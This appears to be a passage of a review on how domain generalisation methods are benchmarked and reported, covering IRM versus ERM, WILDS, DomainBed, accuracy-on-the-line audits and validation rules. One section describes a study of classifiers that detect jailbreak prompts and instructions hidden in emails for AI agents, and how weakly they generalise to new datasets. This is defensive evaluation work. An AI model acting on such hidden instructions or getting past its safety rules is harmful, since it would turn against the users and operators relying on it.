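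Qiao and Low's results on Waterbirds are also mixed. When they split the training images into two domains whose bird–background associations differed by less than two percentage points, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 78.5%, against 81.5% for ERM. When they made each of the four groups its own domain, IRM scored 87.0% and ERM 86.7%. The more informative domains helped IRM catch up, but ERM improved too, by about 5 points. On the celebrity faces, IRM was ahead of ERM with the less informative domains and level with it with the more informative ones.

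In WILDS, the closest evidence on the effect of the number of domains is that ERM did much better on iWildCam when trained on labelled photographs from thousands more cameras. The extra cameras added both domains and examples, so this result does not show which mattered.

### Labels that change their meaning

All of these theories assume that the stable features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. In real data, that relation can change because hospitals label differently. Mount Sinai, for example, used a looser standard for pneumonia.

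If a new hospital labels 10% of its images differently from the training hospitals, a model that applies the training hospitals' standard perfectly will score 90% there, and ignoring the background or the stain cannot raise that score. IRM may even lower accuracy if the training hospitals use different standards from each other. The link between signs of pneumonia in the image and the recorded label then differs between those hospitals, so IRM penalises the model for using the features that a doctor would use.

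The measures in *OoD-Bench* assume that images are labelled by the same rule in every domain, so a change in labelling would appear as correlation shift even if no spurious cue were involved. The X-ray data show that labelling standards differ between hospitals, but the idea that this changes which training method does best is still a conjecture.

### Invariance that does not help

Many methods aim for domain-invariant features, meaning features from which nobody could tell which domain an example came from. Galstyan and colleagues examined where this goes wrong by splitting a model's error on unseen domains into four parts:

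- **Underfitting.** The model makes mistakes even on the training domains.
- **Inseparable classes.** The features mix up the classes in the new domain, so even a classifier trained on that domain's labels would fail.
- **Misalignment.** The features separate the classes in each domain, but no single classifier works for old and new domains together.
- **Wrong classifier.** A classifier that works everywhere exists, but training chose another.

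To measure these parts, they kept the model's features fixed and trained new linear classifiers on them, using labels from the unseen domains. On their five-domain version of Colored MNIST, most methods made only the training domains look alike. The classes remained separable in each domain, and the errors came from misalignment and from choosing the wrong classifier.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, the invariance carried over to the unseen hospital, which was about as hard to distinguish as the training hospitals. But as the features became more invariant, they often became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue there. Inseparable classes were the largest source of error for the models that did well, and more invariant models did not have lower error. Even ERM became more invariant after the first few passes through the data. The share of error from inseparable classes began to vary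 widely between random seeds only after that, which may partly explain why Camelyon17 scores are so noisy.

Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only the final classifier. These features still distinguished the hospitals well.

| Training method | Starting features | Error at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Random, all layers trained | 28.7% |
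| ERM | Pretrained and frozen | 7.7% |
| Group DRO | Pretrained and frozen | 7.8% |
| IRM | Pretrained and frozen | 8.1% |
| Best linear classifier for old and new hospitals together (estimate) | Pretrained and frozen | 6.2% |

ERM's error fell by 21 points without any attempt to hide the hospital's identity from the model, and neither IRM nor Group DRO did better than ERM. This is direct evidence from WILDS data that a model can do well at a new hospital without invariant features. It is weaker evidence that invariance does harm, because the experiment changed both the starting features and whether training could alter them. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is not clear.

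## Do natural benchmarks test reliance on spurious correlations at all?

Natural benchmarks such as WILDS may be a misleading standard for judging Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, although most of the evidence so far uses WILDS that way. If relying on spurious cues doesn't lower accuracy on the new cameras and hospitals in WILDS, a method that removes those cues has nothing to gain there, and ERM can win however heavily it relies on them.

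### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, varying the architecture, training time, random seed and amount of data for each dataset. They tested every model on held-out ID data and on shifted data. When they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points often fell close to a straight line.

The axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2). The line usually lies below the diagonal, so a model may lose a lot of accuracy under the shift, but its in-distribution (ID) accuracy still predicts its accuracy after the shift.

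On FMoW, the WILDS satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation between 162 models. On iWildCam it explained 88.1% for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% for 63 models trained from scratch. Longer training or different hyperparameters generally moved a model along its line. Pretraining on ImageNet also moved models along the line on FMoW, but on iWildCam the pretrained models fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

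On Camelyon17, models' in-distribution accuracy had no linear relationship with their accuracy at the fifth hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% there. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of when a line should appear. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the $d$ features of an example centre on $\mu y$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Under the shift, the centre becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For any linear classifier $\theta$ trained without knowledge of $\Delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

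$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta))\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, and the line has slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the signal shrinks to 70% of its strength and the noise stays the same, a model with 95% ID accuracy should score about 87.5% OOD, and one with 80% should score about 72%. The random part of the shift has little effect when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on.

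A planted cue produces a very different kind of shift, because it moves the test data in exactly the direction that the networks have learned to rely on. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, $\Delta$.

### How far a cue has to shift

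Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat a strong linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy as a warning that a benchmark may be misspecified. They call a train/test split well-specified if the best predictor that uses every cue does worse OOD than the best predictor that uses only stable cues. On any other split, ignoring unstable cues does not improve the best achievable OOD accuracy. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a split is well-specified when the unstable cue's correlation with the label reverses at test, or when its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise.

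A small calculation shows how weak that is. Suppose a classifier using only a stable measurement is right 75% of the time everywhere, and one using only an unstable measurement is right 90% of the time in training. Both measurements are continuous with bell-curve noise, unlike the yes-or-no cues in the earlier two-cue example, so a classifier can add them together. The best weighted sum is right 92.6% of the time in training.

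Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the strengths of the stable and unstable measurements, in units of their noise, and let the unstable one keep a fraction $m$ of its strength at test. The split is well-specified when

$$m < \frac{\mu_s}{\mu_s + \sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_u^2}}$$

The right-hand side is always below one half, so the unstable cue must lose more than half its strength. The stronger the cue was in training, the more it must lose. In this example the threshold is 0.32.

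| Unstable measurement alone, at test | Weighted sum of both | Stable measurement alone | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.6% | 75% | No |
| 80% | 85.5% | 75% | No |
| 66% | 75% | 75% | Borderline |
| 60% | 70.5% | 75% | Yes |
| 50% | 62.3% | 75% | Yes |
| 10% | 20.6% | 75% | Yes |

As in the two-cue example, a real drop (7 points in the second row) does not make the unstable cue worth removing.

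Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a well-specified split will almost never have a perfect accuracy line. Three classifiers from the example show why. Guessing scores 50% on both ID and OOD data, and the stable measurement alone scores 75% on both, so their points lie on the diagonal. On a well-specified split, the weighted sum scores more than 75% ID and less than 75% OOD, so its point is off the diagonal and no straight line can pass through all three.

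### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading benchmarks and found that most still had accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and later CivilComments, where they found that spurious correlations were a concern for text too. A follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations for several of the same kinds of data, using far more models than Miller and colleagues did.

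The table's FMoW and iWildCam figures are the square roots of the R² values that Miller and colleagues report, and its other figures come from the follow-up.

| Dataset | Test data | Number of models | ID–OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.94 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.73 |
| Terra Incognita | One new camera | 2,980 | 0.89 |
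| Chest X-rays | Boston hospital (MIMIC) | 1,800 | 0.86 |
| PACS | Sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 |

By this standard FMoW clearly fails as a test of spurious cues, and iWildCam fails too, at least for pretrained models.

The results for Camelyon17 conflict. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, but the follow-up reports a positive correlation on the full test data for all its benchmarks, including CivilComments and both of Camelyon17's held-out hospitals. The follow-up used 944 models on Camelyon17, with more varied architectures and starting weights. Part of the explanation may be that a collection with some poor models tends to show a stronger correlation than one in which every model scores about 95% ID. Camelyon17 therefore can't be placed firmly in either group.

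Colored MNIST passes only when the reversed domain is the test domain, because colour, the best cue in training, is then far worse than shape. When the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, the training domains have 90% and 10% agreement, so colour is uninformative on average and the best predictor on the pooled data uses shape. DomainBed averages over all three choices of test domain, so its average mixes one split that tests reliance on colour with two that barely do.

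Whether Waterbirds tests reliance on backgrounds depends on the metric. The worst group is usually one where the background suggests the wrong type of bird, so a model that relies more on backgrounds has lower worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy also counts birds on their usual backgrounds, where relying on the background helps.

The theorem does not work in reverse, so a missing line does not show that a split is well-specified. On Camelyon17, for example, the random seed alone can scatter the scores. The audit's evidence is therefore weaker than a list of passes and fails suggests. In their work on benchmark validity, Bell and colleagues test directly whether ERM fails on some groups.

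A clean line among trained models also does not show that a split is misspecified. In the example, with the unstable measurement right 60% of the time at test, a set of ERM models could all weight the two measurements in the proportion that is best for training but differ in how much extra noise they add. Their points would fall exactly on a line with a slope of 0.37, even though the split is well-specified. A model that used only the stable measurement would lie far above that line. The theorem concerns all possible predictors, including that one, but an audit can only correlate models that someone has trained.

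Miller and colleagues trained classical methods such as nearest neighbours alongside neural networks. This makes the problem less likely but does not remove it, since nearly all of these methods simply try to fit the training data. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising ID accuracy is the only way or the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

### Real data where better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

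Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations because they looked at too narrow a set of models. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Ten networks, ten training lengths and ten retraining seeds gave 1,000 ERM models.

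For almost every network, more training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, measured at the fifth hospital. The range of ID accuracy was so narrow that this pattern was easy to miss. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues also trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features, penalizing any two that were sensitive to the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy, and for several networks OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

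The two-measurement example also produces a hump. When the unstable measurement is right 60% of the time at test, a classifier's OOD accuracy rises from 75% to 76.4% as it begins to use that measurement, then falls to 70.5% as its weights approach those that are best for training. A cue that only weakens can therefore produce a hump, but the correlation is negative along the whole range only if the cue becomes useless or reverses.

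Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph. The downward trend disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported such a band in a large study that found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Teney and colleagues apply the same criticism to Lynch and colleagues, who found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on their generated dog images. Lynch and colleagues had tuned all the methods for ID accuracy, so every method scored 98% to 99% ID, which left almost no variation to correlate with OOD accuracy.

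Four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns, including Waterbirds and a set of scientific abstracts classified into 172 subject categories. The test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. On this dataset, the trade-off appeared between training methods as well as between training runs, even though no one had added a spurious cue.

These results show that natural data can contain the conflict that Salaudeen and colleagues look for, but they don't show how common it is, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. Some methods can also get past the trade-off on Camelyon17. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on the WILDS leaderboard exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their own experiments, because those methods add knowledge about the task.

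Teney and colleagues call a training objective "misspecified" when it conflicts with OOD performance, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark "misspecified" when it lacks such a conflict.

Label noise can also reverse the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and label was weaker at test time. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy did worse OOD. The paper shows a similar reversal on FMoW, the dataset with the tightest linear fit in the table above. The correlation stayed positive when training stopped before the model memorised the noisy labels. Qiao and Low found that wrong labels also gave IRM its advantage on Colored MNIST, so noise affects both whether ERM fails and whether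 the failure shows up on the benchmark.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, where data come from several sources and the association between source and label changes, as can happen with pneumonia rates at different hospitals. Across five training seeds, ID worst-group accuracy predicted OOD worst-group accuracy poorly, whereas the strength of the source-label association predicted it well. Five seeds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the ID and OOD scores, but the result suggests that knowing how the association will change can be more useful than another ID test.

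### Searching a test set for hidden failures

A dataset may have accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. The follow-up paper introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of varied models on each dataset's usual training domains, measured each model's ID accuracy, and recorded which OOD examples it classified correctly.

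They then searched for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. Trying every subset is infeasible, so the method gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

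| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share of OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

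On the chest X-rays, where the task is to detect any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs. This subset included infrared images and photographs of partly hidden animals. The photographs left out tended to look more like the training data, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight.

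MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages are the subset sizes. Her claim is stronger than the correlations support. At a correlation of −0.3, ID accuracy explains 9% of the variation between models on the subset, and the model with the highest ID accuracy could still be average there.

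A long enough search may find a subset with a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models into three groups, using one to choose the examples, another to tune the search and the third to measure the correlation they reported. The negative correlation on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families.

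The subset might also simply contain difficult examples. To test this, the team measured the correlation on the examples that the models most often got wrong and found it was close to zero. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data. Subsets of the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, often had positive correlations too. The selected examples therefore differ from those that are merely hard or unusual.

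Finding these subsets is easier than explaining them. On the chest X-rays, the share of images without any finding was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full data (38%), so a change in label balance does not explain the result. The share in a category of lung-lining conditions rose from 61% to 68%, and the subset also differed significantly by sex and race, but these shifts are modest and do not identify the cue. Automatic descriptions of the selected photographs were unreliable. For example, one description suggested for VLCS, a dataset of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

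Wrong test labels could also produce a negative correlation. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. On a subset made up of such X-rays and images that nearly every model gets right, better models would do worse even without a spurious cue. Comparing the subset with the most misclassified images may not rule this out, because those also include hard images on which better models do better, and the two effects could cancel. Testing on held-out models doesn't rule it out either, since every model is scored against the same wrong labels. Labelling can differ between hospitals, as Mount Sinai's looser standard for pneumonia shows.

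A stronger test would hold out examples as well as models. Someone could turn the pattern into a rule, such as "infrared photographs with the animal partly hidden", and check whether models that perform better ID also do worse on photographs that fit the rule from cameras the search never used.

The results for large vision-language models fit the idea that the subsets reflect something learned from the training data. Without fine-tuning, these models had positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They had not learned the training hospitals' cues, so those cues could not mislead them. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against calling this robustness, because the ID data may be as unfamiliar to such a model as the OOD data, or both may have been in its internet training data.

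### A poor test of cues can be a sound test of deployment

Koh and colleagues chose shifts that cause problems in practice, whether or not ignoring a cue would help. FMoW can fail the audit's test and still be informative, because a model trained on older satellite images loses accuracy on later images of Africa. If higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy on FMoW, a better general-purpose network is a sensible remedy, and a user has no reason to prefer IRM.

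In the follow-up, Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, which they trace to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it still holds across all of the new data. They answer that a cue reflecting social bias, such as a link between gender and occupation, may persist in both the training and the test data. Average accuracy then stays high while the cue harms the people who don't fit it. That is a good reason to report results for subgroups, but it does not show that the average is wrong for someone whose users resemble the test data.

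Evidence from outside image classification suggests that ignoring cues often lowers accuracy under natural shifts. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they compared a predictor that used only features that influence the outcome with one that used every available feature. They report that the predictor with every feature was more accurate both ID and OOD in all 16 tasks, and that restricting the features did not reduce the drop in accuracy from ID to OOD.

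None of these 16 tasks would be well-specified if the causal features were the stable ones, but *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes that they were. Some non-causal features were stable across the domains, so using them helped, while the relation between several causal features and the outcome changed. The paper attributes the results to a failure of the assumptions behind causal prediction, since Nastl and Hardt did not check that features were stable before including them. This weakens the case against using stable features, but it doesn't provide a natural task on which removing unstable ones would have helped.

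The misspecification argument is strongest where failures are rare and serious. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that learned to detect the chest tube doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. The patients who most need the classifier are those without a tube. If a second hospital's X-rays also show mostly treated patients, the classifier will do well there on average, and the benchmark won't reveal the failure.

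Benchmarks with few test domains can also miss a cue that reverses only occasionally. If a cue reversed at one hospital in twenty, a benchmark with a single test hospital, like Camelyon17, would have a 95% chance of missing the reversal. At the same rate, iWildCam, with 48 test cameras, would probably include two or three reversals, but they would have little effect on a score pooled over all the cameras.

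## How should a benchmark be chosen, and its results reported?

The right benchmark depends on the claim it has to support. A researcher may want to claim that a method ignores a particular cue, that it helps at new sites, or that a trained model is safe to use at one site. A result that is good evidence for one of these claims can be misleading about another.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that would mislead |
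|---|---|---|
| The method ignores a given cue | Data with that cue planted at several strengths | A natural shift under which the cue still helps |
| The method helps at new sites | Many whole sites, each held out of training | One planted cue, or a random split of the data |
| The model is safe to use here | Recent labelled data from this site, by patient group | An average over other sites |

### Ignoring a given cue

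Manually confounded benchmarks are well suited to testing claims about a known cue, but most natural benchmarks are not, because a method could rely on an unstable cue and still rank near the top of a natural benchmark like FMoW.

A result on coloured digits is weak evidence of whether a method will ignore the type of X-ray scanner. A semi-synthetic design is closer to the real problem because it takes real data and adds a cue or strengthens an existing one. Zech and colleagues did this when they split pneumonia cases unevenly between two hospitals. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) provides a general tool for resampling any dataset in which each example has a class label and another annotated attribute.

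The user sets three numbers between 0 and 1. For two classes and a two-valued attribute, $d_{ls}$ is the share of one class, $d_{cs}$ is the share of one attribute value, and $d_{sc}$ is the share of examples on which class and attribute agree. Suppose that the class is pneumonia and the attribute is a portable scanner. They agree for sick patients on portable scanners and healthy patients on fixed ones. Out of $n$ X-rays, the number of sick patients on portable scanners must then be

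$$n_{\text{sick, portable}} = \frac{n}{2}\,(d_{sc} + d_{ls} + d_{cs} - 1)$$

and the other three group sizes follow by subtraction. Take 20,000 X-rays, with 10% of patients sick and 40% on portable scanners. With $d_{sc} = 0.58$, the disease rate is 10% on both kinds of scanner, so the scanner carries no information. With $d_{sc} = 0.66$, the rate is 20% on portable scanners and 3.3% on fixed ones. With 0.70, every sick patient is on a portable scanner. Jiang and Teney describe 0.5 as the absence of a shift, but for $d_{sc}$ this holds only if at least one of the other two numbers is also 0.5.

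The test set stays the same at every cue strength, with equal numbers in every group. A team can then plot worst-group accuracy against cue strength for ERM and the new method, and see whether the new method overtakes ERM at a strength that occurs in the team's own data. This matters because Zhang and colleagues found significant gains on clinical data only when the planted cue was extreme.

Jiang and Teney also used the resampled datasets to train a model that recommends one of five methods (ERM, Group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and a method that adjusts the classifier's margins). The model uses only properties of the dataset, such as its size and the three shift numbers. Following its recommendations gave lower worst-group error than always using any one method. Bell and colleagues' rule of using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$ has the same aim but requires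 some training on the new data.

Resampling can only tie the label to a cue that someone has annotated. Because it only changes the proportions of existing examples, it also cannot imitate a scanner that is absent from the original data.

### Helping at new sites

A claim that a model works at new sites should be tested on whole sites held out of training. Results on a benchmark with a planted cue can be badly misleading for such a claim, as IRM's results on Colored MNIST and WILDS show. A random split is also misleading, because it makes a model look almost perfect.

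*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared two ways of testing classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get a chatbot past its safety rules or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will process. The classifiers were logistic regressions on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and the 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets. In cross-validation where every dataset contributed to both training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912, so the share of malicious–benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

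Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label, much as recognising Mount Sinai helped to predict pneumonia. But accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. On one with equal numbers of each class, accuracy on new prompts was 94.5% when the training data included that dataset and 69.1% when it did not, although the two figures come from different samples. None of seven standard remedies, including DANN and reweighting, eliminated the drop.

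A random split can also inflate scores by putting near-copies of training images in the validation set. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) examined this problem in VisDrone, which has 10,209 images from 288 drone videos, with neighbouring frames that look almost the same. The paper's alternative keeps each video together, uses a pretrained network to group similar scenes, and assigns whole groups to one side of the split while keeping the class proportions steady. This removed 98.5% of the near-copies across the split. On wheat images, the groups largely matched the true regions even though the method had no location data, so it may help when a dataset has no record of its sites.

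A benchmark that keeps near-copies in the same split still needs to test on new sites. One new site is rarely enough, since methods ranked differently on the fourth and fifth hospitals in Camelyon17. Fomin notes that if the sources were all collected in similar ways, holding one out will understate the drop in performance in real use.

### Being safe to use here

Benchmarks predict how models rank better than they predict a model's accuracy at a particular hospital, and safety there depends on that accuracy. Koh and colleagues call an independent test set from a different hospital the gold standard for medical models, but warn that even one such hospital may not be enough. A team that plans to use a model at one hospital should test it on labelled data from that hospital and report the results for each important group of patients.

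Even a good local score can go out of date. Sudden events offer a natural experiment, because researchers did not create the shift but know when it happened. Koh and colleagues mention the COVID-19 epidemic, which affected the distribution of chest X-rays, and a switch between electronic record systems, which lowered models' performance.

To use the epidemic as a test, a hospital could train one model on X-rays from 2017 and 2018 and test it on those from 2019, then train another on 2018 and 2019 and test it on 2020. The first model's drop in performance measures ordinary change from one year to the next, so only the additional drop in 2020 could be due to the epidemic. A third model, trained partly on 2020 data and tested on the rest of that year, would show whether the 2020 X-rays were simply harder to classify.

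This design tests a real disruption, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one cue, because the patients, the scanners and the doctors' use of the word "pneumonia" may all have changed at once. An epidemic is also a single event, so good performance during it would not show that a model works at other hospitals.

A model can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a doctor. Koh and colleagues note that this can keep accuracy high on the remaining cases after a shift, but that it is hard to keep the abstention rate at the intended level and that confidence estimates drift over time. A local test should therefore measure the model's abstention rate as well as its accuracy.

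### Three ways to choose the settings

Whichever benchmark researchers choose, they have to select hyperparameters and a stopping point without validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until it includes a rule for making these choices. DomainBed has three selection rules, which give very different scores on Colored MNIST. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives ERM's average over the other six datasets.

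| Rule | Validation data | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | A fifth of each training domain, pooled | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation | A fifth of the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% |

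Training-domain validation assumes that the test data resemble the training data. On Colored MNIST, colour and label are linked in the same way in the validation and training images, so this method favours settings that make a model use colour. ERM's 52% is about what a model would average if it scored 10% on the reversed domain and 73% on each of the other two.

Leave-one-domain-out assumes that the training and test domains all come from one larger population. For each setting, DomainBed trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and validating on it. It then retrains on all the training domains with the best setting. This should favour models that cope with change, but Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so each validation model trains on just one, and IRM has no second domain to compare it with. If one of the two is the reversed domain, a model that learns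 colour from either fails on the other, and the best validation score may come from a setting under which the model learns very little. This may be why both methods did so badly under this rule.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit test-domain validation to 20 evaluations on the test domain per method, one for each setting, and do not allow early stopping. Even with these limits, they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they ask researchers to label such results clearly.

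WILDS seems to contradict DomainBed on whether validation data should come from new domains. In DomainBed, ERM averaged 67.0% with training-domain validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that validating on new domains rather than on the training domains raised ERM's out-of-distribution score by 4.5 points on Camelyon17, 1.2 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, and made no difference on three other datasets.

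The conflict is smaller than it looks. Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in DomainBed, and on the other six datasets the gap is only 0.8 points. The gain on Camelyon17 is less than two standard errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may come from the number and variety of domains. A WILDS dataset often has many similar domains, so performance on one unfamiliar camera is a good predictor of performance on another. DomainBed's domains are few and very different, and a model's score on cartoons may be a poor predictor of its score on photographs. Leave-one-domain-out validation also chooses settings using models trained on fewer domains than the final model, whereas WILDS sets aside validation domains and tests the same model that it validated.

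A team with many similar sites should validate on sites outside the training set. A team with only two or three very different sites may be safer pooling validation data from the training sites, but that data cannot show whether the model relies on a cue that all those sites share.

### Leakage from test domains and pretraining

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that test data can influence a result even when researchers follow the rules. A researcher who has seen earlier test scores may use them to narrow the range of settings to search. DomainBed makes this easier to exploit because it tunes a separate model for each test domain.

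Yu and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing settings on the test data. On one half of NICO++, the gain was 1.26 points when settings were chosen to suit one test domain, 0.84 when the same settings had to suit two, and 0.72 for three. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

Pretraining is the other source of leakage. Most methods start from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many test domains contain similar photographs. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains with training only its last layer, which relies much more on what the network learned from ImageNet. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for full fine-tuning. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet,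 training only the last layer scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning. When the test images resemble ImageNet, much of the score seems to come from ImageNet rather than the training domains.

They recommend starting from random weights or from a network pretrained without labels. They reran ten methods with such a network and, on the two largest datasets, tested each model on more than one domain. Fishr fell from third to eighth in the ranking and RSC rose from seventh to second, while SWAD, which seeks solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights, stayed first. Many of the methods are within a point of each other, so some of these changes may be noise.

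Whether pretraining counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know what a training method adds should use a network that has not already learned the answer. A hospital that wants the most accurate classifier should use the best pretrained network it can get. Yu and colleagues agree that strong pretraining is the right choice when the aim is a better test score.

### What to report

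A comparison needs an ERM baseline tuned as carefully as the new method, as in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, reused them for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and then tuned only the penalties of CORAL and IRM. That may have favoured ERM slightly, whereas papers that propose a method are more likely to favour that method.

Readers also need an ID score measured on the test distribution, such as the mixed-to-test score for the wheat images, to tell whether the shift lowers performance or the test site is just hard. Koh and colleagues ask for ordinary ID scores alongside the OOD scores, because comparing the two helps show whether a method reduces the effect of the shift or is more accurate everywhere.

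Readers can interpret repeated runs only if the paper says what changed between them. WILDS mostly changes the random seed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also drew new hyperparameters and data splits for each repeat, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. A paper should also say whether its error bars are standard deviations, which describe the spread of single runs, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average. With ten runs, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

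Averages should come with results for each domain and for the worst group. Fomin's classifier was right on 81.8% of prompts from held-out datasets overall, but its accuracy was 99.6% on one benign dataset and only 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The average would badly mislead a user who wants to block harmful requests.

Averages over benchmarks that measure different things are even worse. When DomainBed used test-domain validation, IRM averaged 69.2% over the seven datasets and ERM 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, the one dataset with a reversed cue, and would mislead anyone choosing a method for new cameras.

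### An example: X-rays at a new hospital

Suppose a team wants to use a pneumonia classifier at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The team has labelled X-rays from five other hospitals, A to E, and can pay radiologists to label 600 X-rays from the new one. The numbers below are invented.

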